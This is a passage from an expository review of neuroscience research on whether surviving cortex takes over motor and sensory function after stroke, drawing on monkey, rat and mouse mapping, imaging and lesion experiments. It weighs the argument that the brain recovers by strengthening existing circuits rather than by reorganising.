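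The difference between fitters and non-fitters is more informative about takeover than the 70 per cent figure. Surviving cortex can control the hand only if its signals reach the spinal cord, and a small infarct in the internal capsule can cut off even a healthy premotor cortex. This would explain why damage to the corticospinal tract predicts poor recovery even among patients with the same initial score. This association does not show that premotor cortex takes over in patients who recover, because surviving M1 neurons need the same tract.

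## Motor maps after infarcts in squirrel monkeys

When a stroke destroys part of the M1 hand area, the nearest tissue that could take over is the rest of the hand area. In 1950 Glees and Cole looked for this takeover in monkeys. They located the thumb area by stimulating the surface of the cortex, removed it, and stimulated the cortex again once the animals had recovered. The thumb area had reappeared in the intact cortex beside the gap. According to Nudo and colleagues, Leyton and Sherrington had found the opposite in chimpanzees in 1917. After the animals recovered, stimulating the cortex around the gap did not move the hand.

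Few physiologists pursued the disagreement until the mid-1980s. In the 1990s Randolph Nudo's laboratory returned to it with much finer electrodes and found that the hand area beside a small infarct could shrink or grow, depending on what the monkeys practised afterwards. Many neuroscientists took the growth as strong evidence that remapping restores the use of the hand. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) argues that the same experiments undermine this view, because monkeys whose hand area shrank also regained their dexterity.

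### The food wells and the map

The monkeys worked at a clear plastic board fixed to the front of the cage. Nudo describes wells of several sizes, the widest large enough for the whole hand and the narrowest for only one or two fingers. The experimenters put small flavoured pellets in the wells one at a time. Monkeys are clumsy at this at first, but within a week or two they retrieve 500 to 600 pellets a day. In the infarct experiments, the experimenters again measured skill by counting finger movements per pellet at a small well.

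To map the cortex, the experimenters sedate the monkey with ketamine and lower a glass electrode, with a tip 10 to 20 micrometres wide, straight down into M1. They stop at a depth of 1.75 millimetres, in the layer that contains the cell bodies of the corticospinal neurons, where it takes the least current to produce a movement. They then pass 13 pulses, each lasting 0.2 milliseconds, at a rate of 350 per second, so the train takes about 35 milliseconds. The current never exceeds 30 microamperes. They note which joint moves, if any, and mark the site on a picture of the cortex. They then repeat the procedure a quarter of a millimetre away, and continue until they have covered the area, which took 321 sites in one of Nudo's maps.

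On a grid this fine, each site represents about 0.06 square millimetres of cortex. The size of the hand area is the combined area of all sites where stimulation moves the fingers, wrist or forearm. In a healthy squirrel monkey, these sites form a patch with shoulder sites on three sides. The cortex behind the patch receives sensation from the body, and such weak currents rarely cause movement there. Hand areas differ greatly in size between monkeys, so experimenters compare each new map with the same animal's baseline. They can map an animal several times because the electrode does so little damage.

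Practice can change a monkey's motor map even without an injury. Nudo describes three healthy monkeys that trained on the board for 10 or 11 days. Their finger area grew, while their wrist and shoulder areas shrank. A fourth monkey learned to turn an eye-bolt instead, and its wrist and forearm areas grew while its finger area shrank. Other monkeys took pellets only from the widest well, which they could do with an ordinary grasp, and their finger area did not expand. The expansion seems to come from learning a new skill, since using the hand a great deal was not enough to produce it.

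### Four experiments after an infarct

The first infarct experiment, by Nudo and Milliken (1996), tested what happens without training. The infarct destroyed about 30 per cent of the hand area, and the monkeys recovered in their cages with both hands free. At many sites beside the infarct, stimulation that had once moved the fingers or wrist now moved the elbow or shoulder. After a month, the spared part of the hand area had shrunk to less than half its original size. It grew back slowly, reaching about 75 per cent of the original area in other monkeys that the laboratory followed for four months.

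These percentages refer to the surviving cortex, so the total loss was larger. If a monkey had a hand area of 10 square millimetres and the infarct destroyed 3, the remaining 7 would have shrunk to less than 3.5 within a month. Hosp and Luft (2011), in *Cortical Plasticity during Motor Learning and Recovery after Ischemic Stroke*, apply the same figures to the finger area alone, but Nudo and colleagues, reviewing their own experiments, give them for the whole hand.

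The second experiment, reported in *Neural substrates for the effects of rehabilitative training on motor recovery* (Nudo, 1996), added training. Monkeys with similar infarcts practised the pellet task from five days after the infarct until they had regained their former skill. These monkeys did not lose hand area. Their spared hand area grew by about 10 per cent on average, or from 7 to 7.7 square millimetres in the example above, and in some of them it spread into cortex that had previously moved the elbow and shoulder.

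The trained monkeys also wore a jacket that restrained the good hand. Friel, in *Behaviour-Induced Neural Events after Brain Injury*, explains that a monkey with both arms free often picks up the pellets with its good hand and can't be instructed to use the weak one. The jacket alone might have preserved the map by making the monkeys use the weak hand all day. Friel and colleagues tested this in a third experiment, published in 2000, in which monkeys wore the jacket but were not trained.

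The jacket alone did not preserve the hand area. Friel and Nudo (1998), in *Comparison of the Effects of Different Rehabilitative Strategies on Reorganization*, report that after a month both the finger area and the wrist and forearm area had shrunk. The loss was no different from that in monkeys without a jacket, and the hand area was significantly smaller than in trained monkeys. In some animals that wore the jacket for up to a year, the hand area was still only 80 per cent of its original size.

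Friel and Nudo concluded that the weak hand must repeat the same movements many times to keep its area. The jacketed monkeys had to use the weak hand for everything in the cage, so ordinary use is evidently not enough. But the trained monkeys' task was difficult as well as repetitive, and the results from healthy monkeys at the widest well suggest that difficulty may matter more. To separate the effects of repetition and difficulty, experimenters would have to give injured monkeys hundreds of easy retrievals a day.

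Disuse does not fully explain the shrinkage either. Healthy squirrel monkeys that wore a soft cast on the preferred hand for weeks or months lost finger area, but their wrist and forearm areas grew, and the hand area as a whole stayed the same size. After an infarct, the whole hand area shrank, even in monkeys that had to use the hand.

The fourth experiment delayed the training. Barbay, Plautz and colleagues (2006), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of delayed training following a small ischemic infarct*, trained five monkeys before the infarct and again a month after it. They mapped M1 before the infarct and at one and two months after it. By one month, the spared hand area had shrunk greatly, as in other monkeys that had not been trained after their infarcts. It was still small after the training, although the monkeys had recovered their skill about as well as those trained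 early.

The late training may still have affected the map in another way. At more sites than before, a single train of pulses evoked two movements at once that normally occur separately. Nudo found that such combined responses appeared in healthy monkeys after training on the pellet task, and he suggests that repeatedly making two movements together links cortical sites. Barbay and colleagues' monkeys may have formed similar links without regaining any hand area. Because all five monkeys received training, however, the study cannot rule out that the infarct alone caused the change.

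| Experiment | After the infarct | Skill at the pellet task | Hand area spared by the infarct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudo and Milliken, 1996 | No jacket or training | Back to its former level in about two months | Less than half its original size at one month |
| Nudo, 1996 | Jacket, with training from day 5 | Back to its former level in three to four weeks | About 10 per cent larger than before |
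| Friel and colleagues, 2000 | Jacket without training | No measurable difference from the other groups | Shrank as much as without the jacket |
| Barbay and colleagues, 2006 | Training from one month | Similar to early training | Much smaller at one month and still small at two |

All the groups were small. Discover's *Exercising the Brain* reports 13 monkeys in the 1996 training experiment: four with an infarct and training, five with an infarct but no training, and four with no injury. Makin and Krakauer report three trained monkeys rather than four. With either count, the average growth of 10 per cent is uncertain. The contrast with the untrained monkeys is firmer because they lost so much more.

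### Dexterity without a larger hand area

Makin and Krakauer argue that if monkeys needed a larger hand area to regain their dexterity, those whose hand area shrank should have stayed clumsy. But Nudo and Milliken's monkeys regained their former dexterity even though elbow and shoulder sites replaced finger sites beside the infarct. Makin and Krakauer conclude that a larger map is at best a sign that an animal has trained. They extend the argument to reorganisation, which they define strictly as an area acquiring a new function, because remapping was supposed to be the evidence for it.

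Barbay and colleagues' monkeys trained on the same kind of task and ended up with similar skill, but their hand area stayed small. Training can therefore accompany full recovery without enlarging the map. This counts against the explanation that training restores hand use by enlarging the hand area, while untrained monkeys recover more slowly in some other way. However, Barbay and colleagues' monkeys may have already recovered much of their skill during the month before training began, and the training may have added little.

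The speed of recovery seems to suggest that the map plays a role. Trained monkeys recovered in three to four weeks and untrained monkeys in about two months, so a larger hand area might speed up recovery without being essential. But practice could also speed up recovery by strengthening other pathways or teaching the monkey a better grip, and enlarge the map as a side effect. The two groups also came from separate experiments, and the untrained monkeys could not be tested often without giving them practice, so their recovery is harder to date precisely.

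Nudo and colleagues are more cautious about behaviour than many who cite them. By 2001 they had been unable to show that what a monkey did after the infarct affected its motor ability. They suggest three reasons: the groups were small and the animals varied widely, the count of finger flexions may have missed subtle differences, and the infarcts were so small that all the monkeys may have compensated quickly. This weakens the evidence that training sped up recovery. It also weakens Makin and Krakauer's premise that monkeys with large and small hand areas recovered equally well, because failing to find a difference in a few animals does not show that there was none.

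The second reason is the most serious, because untrained monkeys may have learned to use the elbow and shoulder more when retrieving pellets. This would explain why the elbow and shoulder areas grew, and counting finger flexions could fail to reveal the change. Nudo describes a similar pattern in rats with a bruise in their equivalent of M1. The forelimb map in their premotor area kept its normal size, but it had fewer finger sites and more elbow and shoulder sites. The rats got better at reaching for pellets without fully recovering, and Nudo suspects that the map reflected compensatory movements. Friel and Nudo found that trained monkeys also changed their grips, so a preserved hand area does not guarantee that the old movement has returned.

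The monkey experiments therefore support only the conclusion that, after a small infarct, a monkey does not need a larger hand area to retrieve pellets with as few finger movements as before. A larger area may still help it restore the original movement, or recover from a larger infarct that leaves less spare capacity in the surviving hand area.

### Whether the map changes before the skill returns

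If a larger map causes an improvement, the map should grow before the improvement appears. Nishibe, Urban and colleagues (2015) tested this in rats in *Rehabilitative Training Promotes Rapid Motor Recovery but Delayed Motor Map Reorganization*. Some rats began training on a reaching task eight days after an infarct in M1, and others recovered without training. The experimenters mapped the motor cortex of some rats on day 18, when training ended, and of others on day 38.

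Trained rats improved faster in the success and quality of their reaching. Yet on day 18 both groups had unusually small forelimb maps. By day 38 the trained rats' maps had grown to a normal size and were significantly larger than the untrained rats'. This growth cannot have caused an improvement that was already present on day 18. It might have helped the trained rats keep their advantage over the next three weeks, though it could equally be a late result of training.

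Healthy rats show the same order of events when they learn a skill. Hosp and Luft review experiments in which the forelimb map expanded only between days 7 and 10 of training, when the rats had stopped improving. After eight days of rest, the map was back to its former size but the rats still had the skill, so the enlarged map cannot be where they store it in the long term. Hosp and Luft suggest that the enlarged map may indicate a temporary state in which the cortex can store new movements, or a temporary store from which the memory later moves elsewhere. In either case, a monkey's hand area could have grown and shrunk again between two mapping sessions, so a small map at two months does not rule out earlier growth.

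The best evidence for a link between maps and recovery comes from a different kind of map, made with longer stimulation. In *A form of motor cortical plasticity that correlates with recovery of function*, Ramanathan, Conner and Tuszynski (2006) stimulated sites in the motor cortex of rats for half a second each, about 15 times as long as in the monkey experiments. The rats often made a recognisable movement of the whole limb rather than a twitch. They reached forward, grasped, or drew the paw back, and at some sites they did these in sequence.

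Researchers trained 26 rats to reach for pellets and then destroyed, on both sides of the brain, the part of the forelimb area that mainly produced the drawing-back movement. The rats' success rate fell by about 80 per cent. Fifteen of them then had five weeks of rehabilitation and regained about half of what they had lost. In the other 11, the area that produced this movement was only a third of its size in uninjured rats, compared with nearly two-thirds in the rehabilitated rats.

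Among the trained rats, those with more cortex for drawing back the paw had recovered better. The size of this area accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in recovery. The areas for grasping and reaching accounted for 21 and 10 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant. Ramanathan and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on whether the cortex can again produce the particular movement that the lesion abolished. If so, the total size of the hand or forelimb area, which the monkey experiments tracked, may be the wrong measure.

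This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. With only 15 rats, chance could easily account for the difference between 49 and 21 per cent. The experimenters also mapped each rat only once, after rehabilitation. A rat whose lesion spared more of the drawing-back area would have a larger area at the end and might also recover better, even if its map had not changed since the injury. Ramanathan and colleagues reduced this problem by expressing each rat's recovery as a share of its own initial deficit, but they could have removed it only by also mapping each rat before rehabilitation.

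An experimenter could also stop the map from changing and see whether recovery suffers. Ramanathan and colleagues cite earlier work in which disrupting remapping significantly reduced recovery in rats. Hosp and Luft describe a similar result in healthy rats, which learned a reaching task less efficiently after damage to the fibres that supply the cortex with acetylcholine, a chemical that helps synapses change. These results suggest that something connected with remapping matters. But this kind of damage also interferes with many changes in the cortex that aren't visible on a map, and the rats might need any of those instead.

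### Larger infarcts and the premotor map

Losing 30 per cent of the hand area leaves a monkey with most of it, but in a later experiment by Frost and colleagues, which Nudo reviews, the infarct destroyed at least half of the M1 hand area in squirrel monkeys. This time the experimenters also mapped the ventral premotor cortex, which has its own hand area. Three months after the infarct, the premotor hand area had grown in every monkey, and most in those that had lost the most of the M1 hand area.

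After smaller infarcts, the premotor hand area shrank instead. It shrank even in some monkeys that had lost nearly all of the M1 territory where ventral premotor fibres end, so losing those connections does not by itself make the premotor hand area grow. Nudo suggests that after a small infarct the rest of M1 can restore the skill, while the premotor area loses some of its input and becomes less responsive, a lasting form of diaschisis. After a large infarct, he thinks, the rest of M1 is not enough, so the monkey has to relearn the task with other areas, and the premotor map expands as it would with any new skill. He compares this with Lashley's equipotentiality.

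The pattern fits a takeover by premotor cortex, but the expansion of the premotor hand area correlated with the size of the infarct. A monkey with a larger infarct is usually more impaired, so greater expansion may mean only that the monkey relies more on compensation. To show that the expansion is useful, researchers would need to find that, among monkeys with infarcts of the same size, those with the greatest expansion recover best.

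### What stimulation can and cannot show

If weak stimulation at a site bends a finger, a working pathway must lead from that site to the finger muscles. Makin and Krakauer therefore consider motor maps more informative than sensory maps, which show only that neurons respond to touch. But a motor map does not show that neurons at the site fire when the monkey reaches into a food well, or that the monkey would fail without them.

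A gradual change in the current needed to evoke a movement can also appear as an abrupt change in the map. Many sites can move more than one joint, and a weak current reveals only the movement that is easiest to evoke. Suppose that at one site a current of 15 microamperes bends a finger and 20 bends the elbow. If the finger later needs 25, the site changes from a finger site to an elbow site, although both pathways were there throughout. If both movements later need more than 30 microamperes, the site no longer appears on the map as responsive. Some of the elbow and shoulder sites that appeared beside the infarcts may have arisen in this way, without any new connections.

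Hosp and Luft point out that stimulation maps depend on the excitability of the cortex as well as on its output pathways, and an infarct can alter both. In patients, magnetic stimulation through the scalp has shown that the cortex near a stroke becomes less excitable, which Nudo attributes to something like diaschisis combined with disuse. A fall and later rise in excitability might therefore explain why the hand area of untrained monkeys shrank in the first month and partly returned by the fourth.

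Damage far from the cortex can also change the motor map. In *Reduction of the hand representation in the ipsilateral primary motor cortex*, experimenters cut one side of the spinal cord in the necks of monkeys. For two weeks, stimulating M1 in the hemisphere opposite the cut did not move the fingers at any site. Sites that moved the fingers began to reappear after about three weeks and eventually formed a stable but smaller hand area. A change in a motor map may therefore originate in the spinal cord, and stimulating the cortex alone cannot show where the change originated.

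The result even depends on how long the current lasts. In maps made with short trains of pulses, the paw and wrist area of healthy rats grows when they learn to reach for pellets. Ramanathan and colleagues found no such effect with half-second trains. Complex movements occupied 2.7 square millimetres of cortex in trained rats and 2.9 in untrained ones, a difference chance could easily explain. Physiologists disagree about whether such long trains engage the circuits an animal uses in natural movement. Neither kind of map shows which sites a recovered monkey depends on. An experimenter can test that only by silencing the sites.

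## What changes in surviving cortex when a map shifts

Silencing a site can show whether a recovered animal depends on it, but not how the site came to serve a different part of the body. Suppose an infarct destroys the patch of a mouse's cortex that responds to touch on one forelimb. Two months later, a neighbouring patch that used to respond only to the hindlimb also responds to the forelimb. At least three processes could have produced this new map.

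When a patch of surviving cortex starts responding to the forelimb after an injury, its neurons may have received forelimb signals all along, but too weakly to make them fire. If inhibition falls after the injury, or the weak connections grow stronger, these neurons begin to fire when something touches the forelimb. Physiologists call this unmasking. In retuning, a neuron that responded to touch on the hindlimb comes to respond mainly to touch on the forelimb, as some connections strengthen and others weaken. Surviving neurons may also sprout new axons, which bring forelimb signals to cells that never received them before.

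An electrode inside a neuron can detect voltage changes too small to make the neuron fire. If touching the forelimb already caused such changes before the injury, the neuron's later firing in response to that touch is unmasking. To demonstrate retuning, experimenters have to follow the same neuron for weeks and see its preference change. If new axons are responsible, touching the forelimb before the injury should cause no voltage change in the neuron, and the neuron should respond only once the axons have had time to grow. A tracer injected into the tissue should then reveal where the axons came from. These processes can also occur together, since a new axon might retune the neuron it reaches.

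Few experiments come close to this. *State-of-the-Art Techniques to Causally Link Neural Plasticity to Functional Recovery in Experimental Stroke Research* (2018) points out that mapping methods cannot resolve single neurons. Calcium imaging can, but it mainly detects firing, so it cannot distinguish an input too weak to make the neuron fire from one that did not exist.

Researchers can sometimes identify unmasking by its speed alone. Makin and Krakauer describe experiments on monkeys in which surgeons cut the median nerve, which carries touch from the palm side of the thumb and first two fingers. Much of the cortex that had served this skin immediately responded to the back of the hand, too soon for any axon to have grown. At first each neuron responded to a large area of skin that overlapped with its neighbours'. These areas became smaller and more orderly over the following weeks and months,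 so slower adjustments evidently followed the unmasking.

### Neurons that respond to several limbs

In *In Vivo Calcium Imaging Reveals Functional Rewiring of Single Somatosensory Neurons after Stroke*, Winship and Murphy (2008) looked for such changes in mice. They destroyed the forelimb area of the somatosensory cortex, the region that receives touch signals from the body. Later they loaded the surviving neurons with a dye that brightens when a neuron fires, and watched them through a microscope while vibrating one limb at a time.

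In uninjured mice, 27 per cent of neurons in the hindlimb area responded to the hindlimb on the opposite side of the body, and only 1.3 per cent to the opposite forelimb. Two weeks after the infarct, vibrating the forelimb produced no visible map, and in three of four mice the neurons in the hindlimb area were as selective as usual. By one month a new forelimb map had appeared around the infarct. It overlapped the hindlimb map, and many neurons in the overlap responded to more than one limb, some to all four. At two months, neurons near the centre of the new areas were more selective again.

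Winship and Murphy also measured the signal from the fibres between the cell bodies, which partly reflects the input an area receives. The table shows the number of images from the hindlimb area in which these fibres responded to each limb.

| Time of imaging | Images | Opposite hindlimb | Opposite forelimb | Hindlimb on the same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No infarct | 23 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 weeks after | 15 | 15 | 1 | 6 |
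| 1 month after | 15 | 15 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 months after | 19 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

The forelimb column fits the idea that hindlimb cortex helps to replace what the infarct destroyed. The last column does not, because responses to the hindlimb on the same side as the infarct became even more common, although that limb's own cortex lies in the other hemisphere and was not lost. A general loss of selectivity, perhaps through weaker inhibition, would explain both columns without any takeover.

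Winship and Murphy conclude that neurons first take on wider roles and then specialise. But the imaging ended with the animal's death, so they had to use different mice at each stage. The results therefore show that the population of neurons differed from one month to the next, but not that any particular neuron changed its preference.

*In Vivo Voltage-Sensitive Dye Imaging in Adult Mice Reveals That Somatosensory Maps* (Brown, Aminoltejari and colleagues, 2009), a later paper from the same laboratory, found that the remapped cortex gained and lost dendritic spines at a high rate and that its responses lasted unusually long. This rapid turnover suggests that neurons were exchanging connections as the map returned, which would go beyond unmasking existing ones. But it does not require axons to grow over long distances, because a new spine can connect to an axon that already passes nearby.

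### Destroying one whisker's column

Zeiger, Marosi and colleagues (2021), in *Barrel cortex plasticity after photothrombotic stroke involves potentiating responses of pre-existing circuits*, imaged the same mice before and after a stroke, so they did not have to compare different animals. They worked in the barrel cortex, where each whisker has its own column of neurons, called a barrel. Many neurons in a barrel respond to its main whisker, but some respond to a neighbouring whisker. They destroyed the barrel for the C1 whisker and imaged a nearby barrel, D3. If surviving neurons take over from dead ones, more neurons in D3 should respond to the C1 whisker after the stroke than before.

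Before the stroke, 14 per cent of the imaged D3 neurons responded to the C1 whisker. Five days afterwards, fewer than 2 per cent did, and the share was still below its original level at one month. A separate test used mice whose neurons turn permanently red if they are active while a certain drug is present. Two months after the stroke, these mice, with only the C1 whisker left on one side, explored a dark cage. The barrels around the infarct contained no more red neurons than the same region in uninjured mice.

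Because the mice might have needed more reason to use the C1 whisker, Zeiger and colleagues plucked all the other whiskers on that side for a month, much as therapists restrain a patient's good hand. In healthy mice, plucking makes neurons shift their preference towards the remaining whiskers. After the stroke, it did not increase the number of neurons that responded to C1. In both plucked and unplucked mice, the share of neurons around the infarct that responded to C1 fell at first and was back to its original level after one to two months.

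Plucking did strengthen the responses. Before the stroke, neurons that responded to the C1 whisker did so 23 per cent of the times it moved. By day 13 this had risen to 31 per cent in the plucked mice and fallen in the others. Zeiger and colleagues conclude that training after a stroke strengthens circuits that already had the function, and that the injured cortex does not recruit other neurons to it.

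The second half of this conclusion is less secure than the first. Some neurons could have gained a response to C1 while others lost it, leaving the percentage stable. In D3, where the share fell from 14 per cent to below 2, the neurons that responded later may not have been those that responded at the start. To rule out recruitment, researchers would have to match individual cells across all sessions. Zeiger and colleagues also rely on earlier evidence that losing a single barrel impairs a mouse, and their recordings do not show whether the more reliable responses helped the animals use the whisker.

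Both findings may hold for the cortex in which they were made. Winship and Murphy destroyed the whole area for a limb, whereas Zeiger and colleagues destroyed the column for a single whisker. Before the injury, many neurons in neighbouring barrels already responded to that whisker, while almost none in the hindlimb area responded to the forelimb. If strengthening existing responses is easier than creating new ones, it would be more likely in barrel cortex.

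*Stroke-induced functional reorganization of individual neurons and neural ensembles* (Sönmez, 2026) tracked individual neurons in the primary motor cortex (M1) as mice ran on a ladder wheel before and after a stroke. The activity of the population changed as the mice recovered, but the conference abstract does not include the number of neurons that changed their role.

### Large shifts in the map and small changes nearby

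A map can also shift when no neuron has become more responsive. Winship and Murphy's maps included every point whose response was at least half the strongest response. Suppose touching the forelimb produces a response of 10 units in the forelimb area and 4 units in a patch behind it. The threshold is 5, so the patch is not on the map. An infarct then destroys the forelimb area, and the response in the patch weakens to 3 units. Since 3 is now the strongest response, the threshold drops to 1.5 and the patch is mapped as the new forelimb area.

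Makin and Krakauer describe a similar artefact in people. After an injection numbed the index finger, brain scans seemed to show the thumb and middle finger taking over its territory. The researchers had assigned each point to whichever finger produced the strongest response, and the numb finger was no longer in the comparison. They found the same apparent takeover in scans made before the injection when they left the index finger out of the analysis.

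*Aberrant cortical activity, functional connectivity, and neural assembly architecture after photothrombotic stroke in mice* (Bandet and Winship, 2024) found signs of this problem after real strokes. Bandet and Winship destroyed the forelimb area and mapped the cortex under anaesthesia before the stroke and eight weeks after it. The forelimb map had moved a considerable distance, into cortex beside the hindlimb area, but this cortex responded less to the forelimb than it had before the stroke. They could not tell whether its response had fallen even further in the first weeks and then partly returned, which would be a kind of unmasking, or whether the map had moved only because of the threshold.

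A threshold is unlikely to explain all of Winship and Murphy's results. They found single neurons that responded strongly to forelimb stimulation in the area to which the forelimb map had moved, but found none there in four uninjured mice.

Bandet and Winship also imaged neurons every week while the mice were awake and moving. Neurons beside the infarct fired less in the first week, and mice with less firing slipped more often from a narrow beam. Firing during movement accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in slips among 15 mice, four of which had not had a stroke. Groups of neurons that fire together stayed abnormal beside the infarct for two months. But the researchers found no significant change in firing, or in the connections they inferred from it, as little as three-quarters of a millimetre from the infarct, even where the map measured under anaesthesia had moved.

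This makes it doubtful that the new map reflects a wholesale change in the tissue, but it does not rule out retuning. The researchers stimulated the limbs only under anaesthesia. In the awake mice, they recorded activity during movement and rest. The firing rate of a neuron that had switched from the hindlimb to the forelimb might not change, so these recordings could miss the switch. A better test would be to touch each limb of an awake mouse and record which neurons respond.

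Some shifts in the map may even be a bad sign. Bowen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Early changes in spatiotemporal dynamics of remapped circuits and global networks*, made smaller or larger infarcts in the forepaw area of 21 mice. They stimulated the paw under anaesthesia one and four weeks later, and measured how evenly the mice used their two forepaws in the first and eighth weeks. The new response stayed within the original forepaw area after the smaller infarcts, but after the larger ones it spread widely and into the other hemisphere, and was less accurately timed to the pulses delivered to the paw.

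Mice with widespread responses recovered less by the eighth week, even after Bowen and colleagues controlled for infarct size. The researchers suggest that this kind of remapping is harmful. It could equally be a symptom, since two infarcts of the same volume can destroy different amounts of important tissue, and the more damaging one might cause both the widespread response and the poor recovery. They measured the infarcts from brain sections at the end of the experiment and had usable sections for only 17 mice. They could test whether the widespread response is harmful by suppressing it and seeing whether the mice recover better.

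### New axons after injury

The evidence for new long-distance axons comes mostly from anatomy. Dancause and colleagues (2005) made infarcts in the M1 hand area of squirrel monkeys and later traced the connections of the ventral premotor cortex. According to Nudo, most of these connections were the same as in uninjured monkeys, but many more premotor axons ended in the hand area of the somatosensory cortex, and more neurons in that area sent axons back. Some premotor axons also changed course near the infarct. In healthy monkeys, M1 connects directly with the somatosensory cortex, and Nudo suggests that sprouting reconnects the motor areas with information about touch after M1 is lost.

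This is strong evidence that axons can grow between distant areas of the adult primate cortex, but it does not show that monkeys need the new connections to recover. The comparison animals were uninjured, and nobody silenced the new connections to see whether the hand became clumsy again.

Some evidence suggests that such connections carry signals. In *Post-ischemic reorganization of sensory responses in cerebral cortex* (2023), experimenters damaged the main forelimb motor area of rats and then tapped the paw. The premotor cortex responded about 50 milliseconds later, even in some animals with extensive damage. In healthy rats, touch is thought to reach the premotor cortex through the main forelimb motor area, so the signal may have taken a new or strengthened route after the damage. In rats with smaller lesions, though, enough of the old route may have survived to carry the signal.

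In *Asynchronous therapy restores motor control by rewiring of the rat corticospinal tract after stroke* (2014), Wahl and colleagues tested whether recovery depended on the new fibres. They gave rats with large strokes an antibody against a protein that stops nerve fibres from growing. Rats that trained intensively after this treatment regained nearly all their forelimb skill. Rats that trained during the treatment did not benefit, and their fibres grew in abnormal patterns.

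The new fibres came from the undamaged half of the forebrain. According to R&D World, they crossed to the other side within the spinal cord and reconnected the circuits of the paralysed limb. Wahl and colleagues gave the neurons that grew these fibres an artificial receptor, so that an otherwise inactive drug would temporarily silence them. When they silenced these neurons in recovered rats, the animals lost much of the skill they had regained.

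This experiment provides the evidence missing from Dancause and colleagues' anatomical work, but it has two limitations. The rats had received a treatment to make fibres grow, so their recovery does not show how much sprouting contributes to spontaneous recovery. The drug may also have silenced some of the few same-side corticospinal fibres that healthy animals have, along with the new ones. Wahl, Büchler and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control*, report that rats also recovered when light stimulation of the undamaged tract replaced the growth-promoting antibody, with intensive training on a schedule.

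### Does the cortex reorganise?

Makin and Krakauer argue that none of the famous examples from stroke, blindness or amputation is a case of reorganisation. They set three criteria for it. An area must acquire a new input or, in the motor cortex, a new output. It must perform a computation that it does not perform in a typical brain. Both changes must also matter for behaviour, which requires the rest of the brain to interpret the area's new signals correctly. They conclude that reorganisation in this sense does not happen at any age, and that the brain recovers by strengthening what was already there.

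The third criterion excludes many changes that look impressive on a map. After monkeys lose all feeling in an arm, their hand area begins to respond to touch on the face. But when researchers stimulated the hand area of a paralysed man who could no longer feel his hand, he felt touch only on the hand. A response to the face is of little use if the rest of the brain still treats activity in the hand area as coming from the hand.

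The second criterion is harder to apply, as an experiment on newborn ferrets shows. Surgeons diverted fibres from the eye into the auditory pathway. When the ferrets grew up, their auditory cortex contained patches of neurons that responded most strongly to lines of a particular orientation, as visual cortex does. The animals could detect a light through this pathway until experimenters destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. Makin and Krakauer accept that the input was new and that the animals used it, but they do not count this as reorganisation, because detecting a light does not require orientation-selective neurons, and auditory and visual cortex may perform the same basic operations on any signal.

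That criticism of the behavioural test is fair, but if researchers take every success to show only that the area already had a general capacity for the task, no experiment could satisfy the second criterion. The claim becomes testable if they say in advance which computations an area can perform and check for them in healthy animals.

Part of the dispute is about words, though Makin and Krakauer insist that it is about more than that. If a hindlimb neuron starts to fire for the forelimb because a weak connection has grown stronger, Winship and Murphy call this rewiring and Makin and Krakauer call it strengthening, even though both sides could agree on every measurement. Researchers also disagree about what "remapping" means. Zeiger and colleagues, who suggest defining the term more precisely, use it only when surviving neurons change their preference to take on the function of dead ones,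 whereas others use it for any change in a map.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense. They still use "functional reorganization" more loosely to describe changes in when the visual cortex is active and which other areas it works with.

Their factual disagreement is about people who were born blind. In these people, parts of the visual cortex respond more strongly to complicated sentences than to simple ones, and more strongly to hard arithmetic than to easy. Xiao and colleagues doubt that unmasking old inputs can explain this, because language and arithmetic have so little in common with vision, but they do not claim that anyone has conclusively shown a new computation. A brain that develops without sight is also a poor guide to what an adult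 brain can do after a stroke.

For stroke, the factual questions are whether surviving neurons already received the signals they later respond to, and whether animals need the new axons that grow. Makin and Krakauer regard a change in an area's long-range connections as qualitative, so the axons that Dancause and colleagues traced are evidence that the first criterion is met. Wahl and colleagues' rats, which could grasp again, seem to meet the first and third criteria, since the undamaged hemisphere gained an output that the animals needed. They meet the second only if moving the other forelimb is a new computation, rather than the old one sent to a new place.

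If the cortex can only strengthen existing connections, therapists should find and train pathways that survived the stroke, as Makin and Krakauer recommend. If new fibres can restore a skill, it also makes sense to develop treatments that help them grow, and the results in rats support trying this.

Vicarious takeover requires much less change than reorganisation in Makin and Krakauer's sense. After an infarct in M1, premotor cortex that already had weak connections to the hand could become necessary for grasping without acquiring a new input or performing a new computation.

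## Takeover by nearby and premotor cortex, tested with a second lesion

Brain scans of some stroke patients show more activity than usual in premotor cortex when they move the weak hand. Premotor cortex may have taken over from M1, but there are other explanations. Motor areas constantly exchange signals, so damage to one changes the activity of the others, whether or not they help to move the hand. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that ventral premotor neurons in both hemispheres of monkeys changed their firing about half an hour after muscimol had silenced the M1 hand area. The changes took many forms and occurred during movements of either hand. The monkeys' grasp was getting worse at the time, not recovering, and three hours after the injection they could not do the task with the affected hand at all.

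A motor map can also change in a region that recovery does not depend on. In *Reduction of the hand representation in the ipsilateral primary motor cortex*, the map changed even in the hemisphere on the same side as the spinal cut, but silencing that hemisphere did not worsen the partly recovered hand.

### The logic of the test

In a second-lesion test, the experimenter waits until the animal has recovered, then destroys or silences the area suspected of having taken over. If the deficit returns, the recovered skill depends on that area. To show that this dependence is new, the experimenter must also make the same lesion in intact animals, which should keep the skill. A recovered brain may also have so little spare capacity that any further damage would cause a relapse. To rule this out, the experimenter damages a different area in another group of recovered animals, which should not relapse.

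Even with both controls, it is possible that premotor cortex did not change after the first lesion. M1 and premotor cortex may each have been able to control the grasp alone. An intact animal would then keep its grasp after losing premotor cortex, but an animal that had already lost M1 would not. The clumsiness after the first lesion counts against this explanation, since a fully capable premotor cortex should have prevented it. However, diaschisis might have temporarily depressed premotor cortex. Whether or not premotor cortex changed, the animal now depends on tissue that it did not need before the injury, which is enough for vicarious takeover.

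An experimenter can use muscimol to test several areas in one animal and, if testing starts early enough, to test the same area before and after the injury. A permanent lesion lasts long enough to show whether the animal can recover again.

### Second strokes in mice

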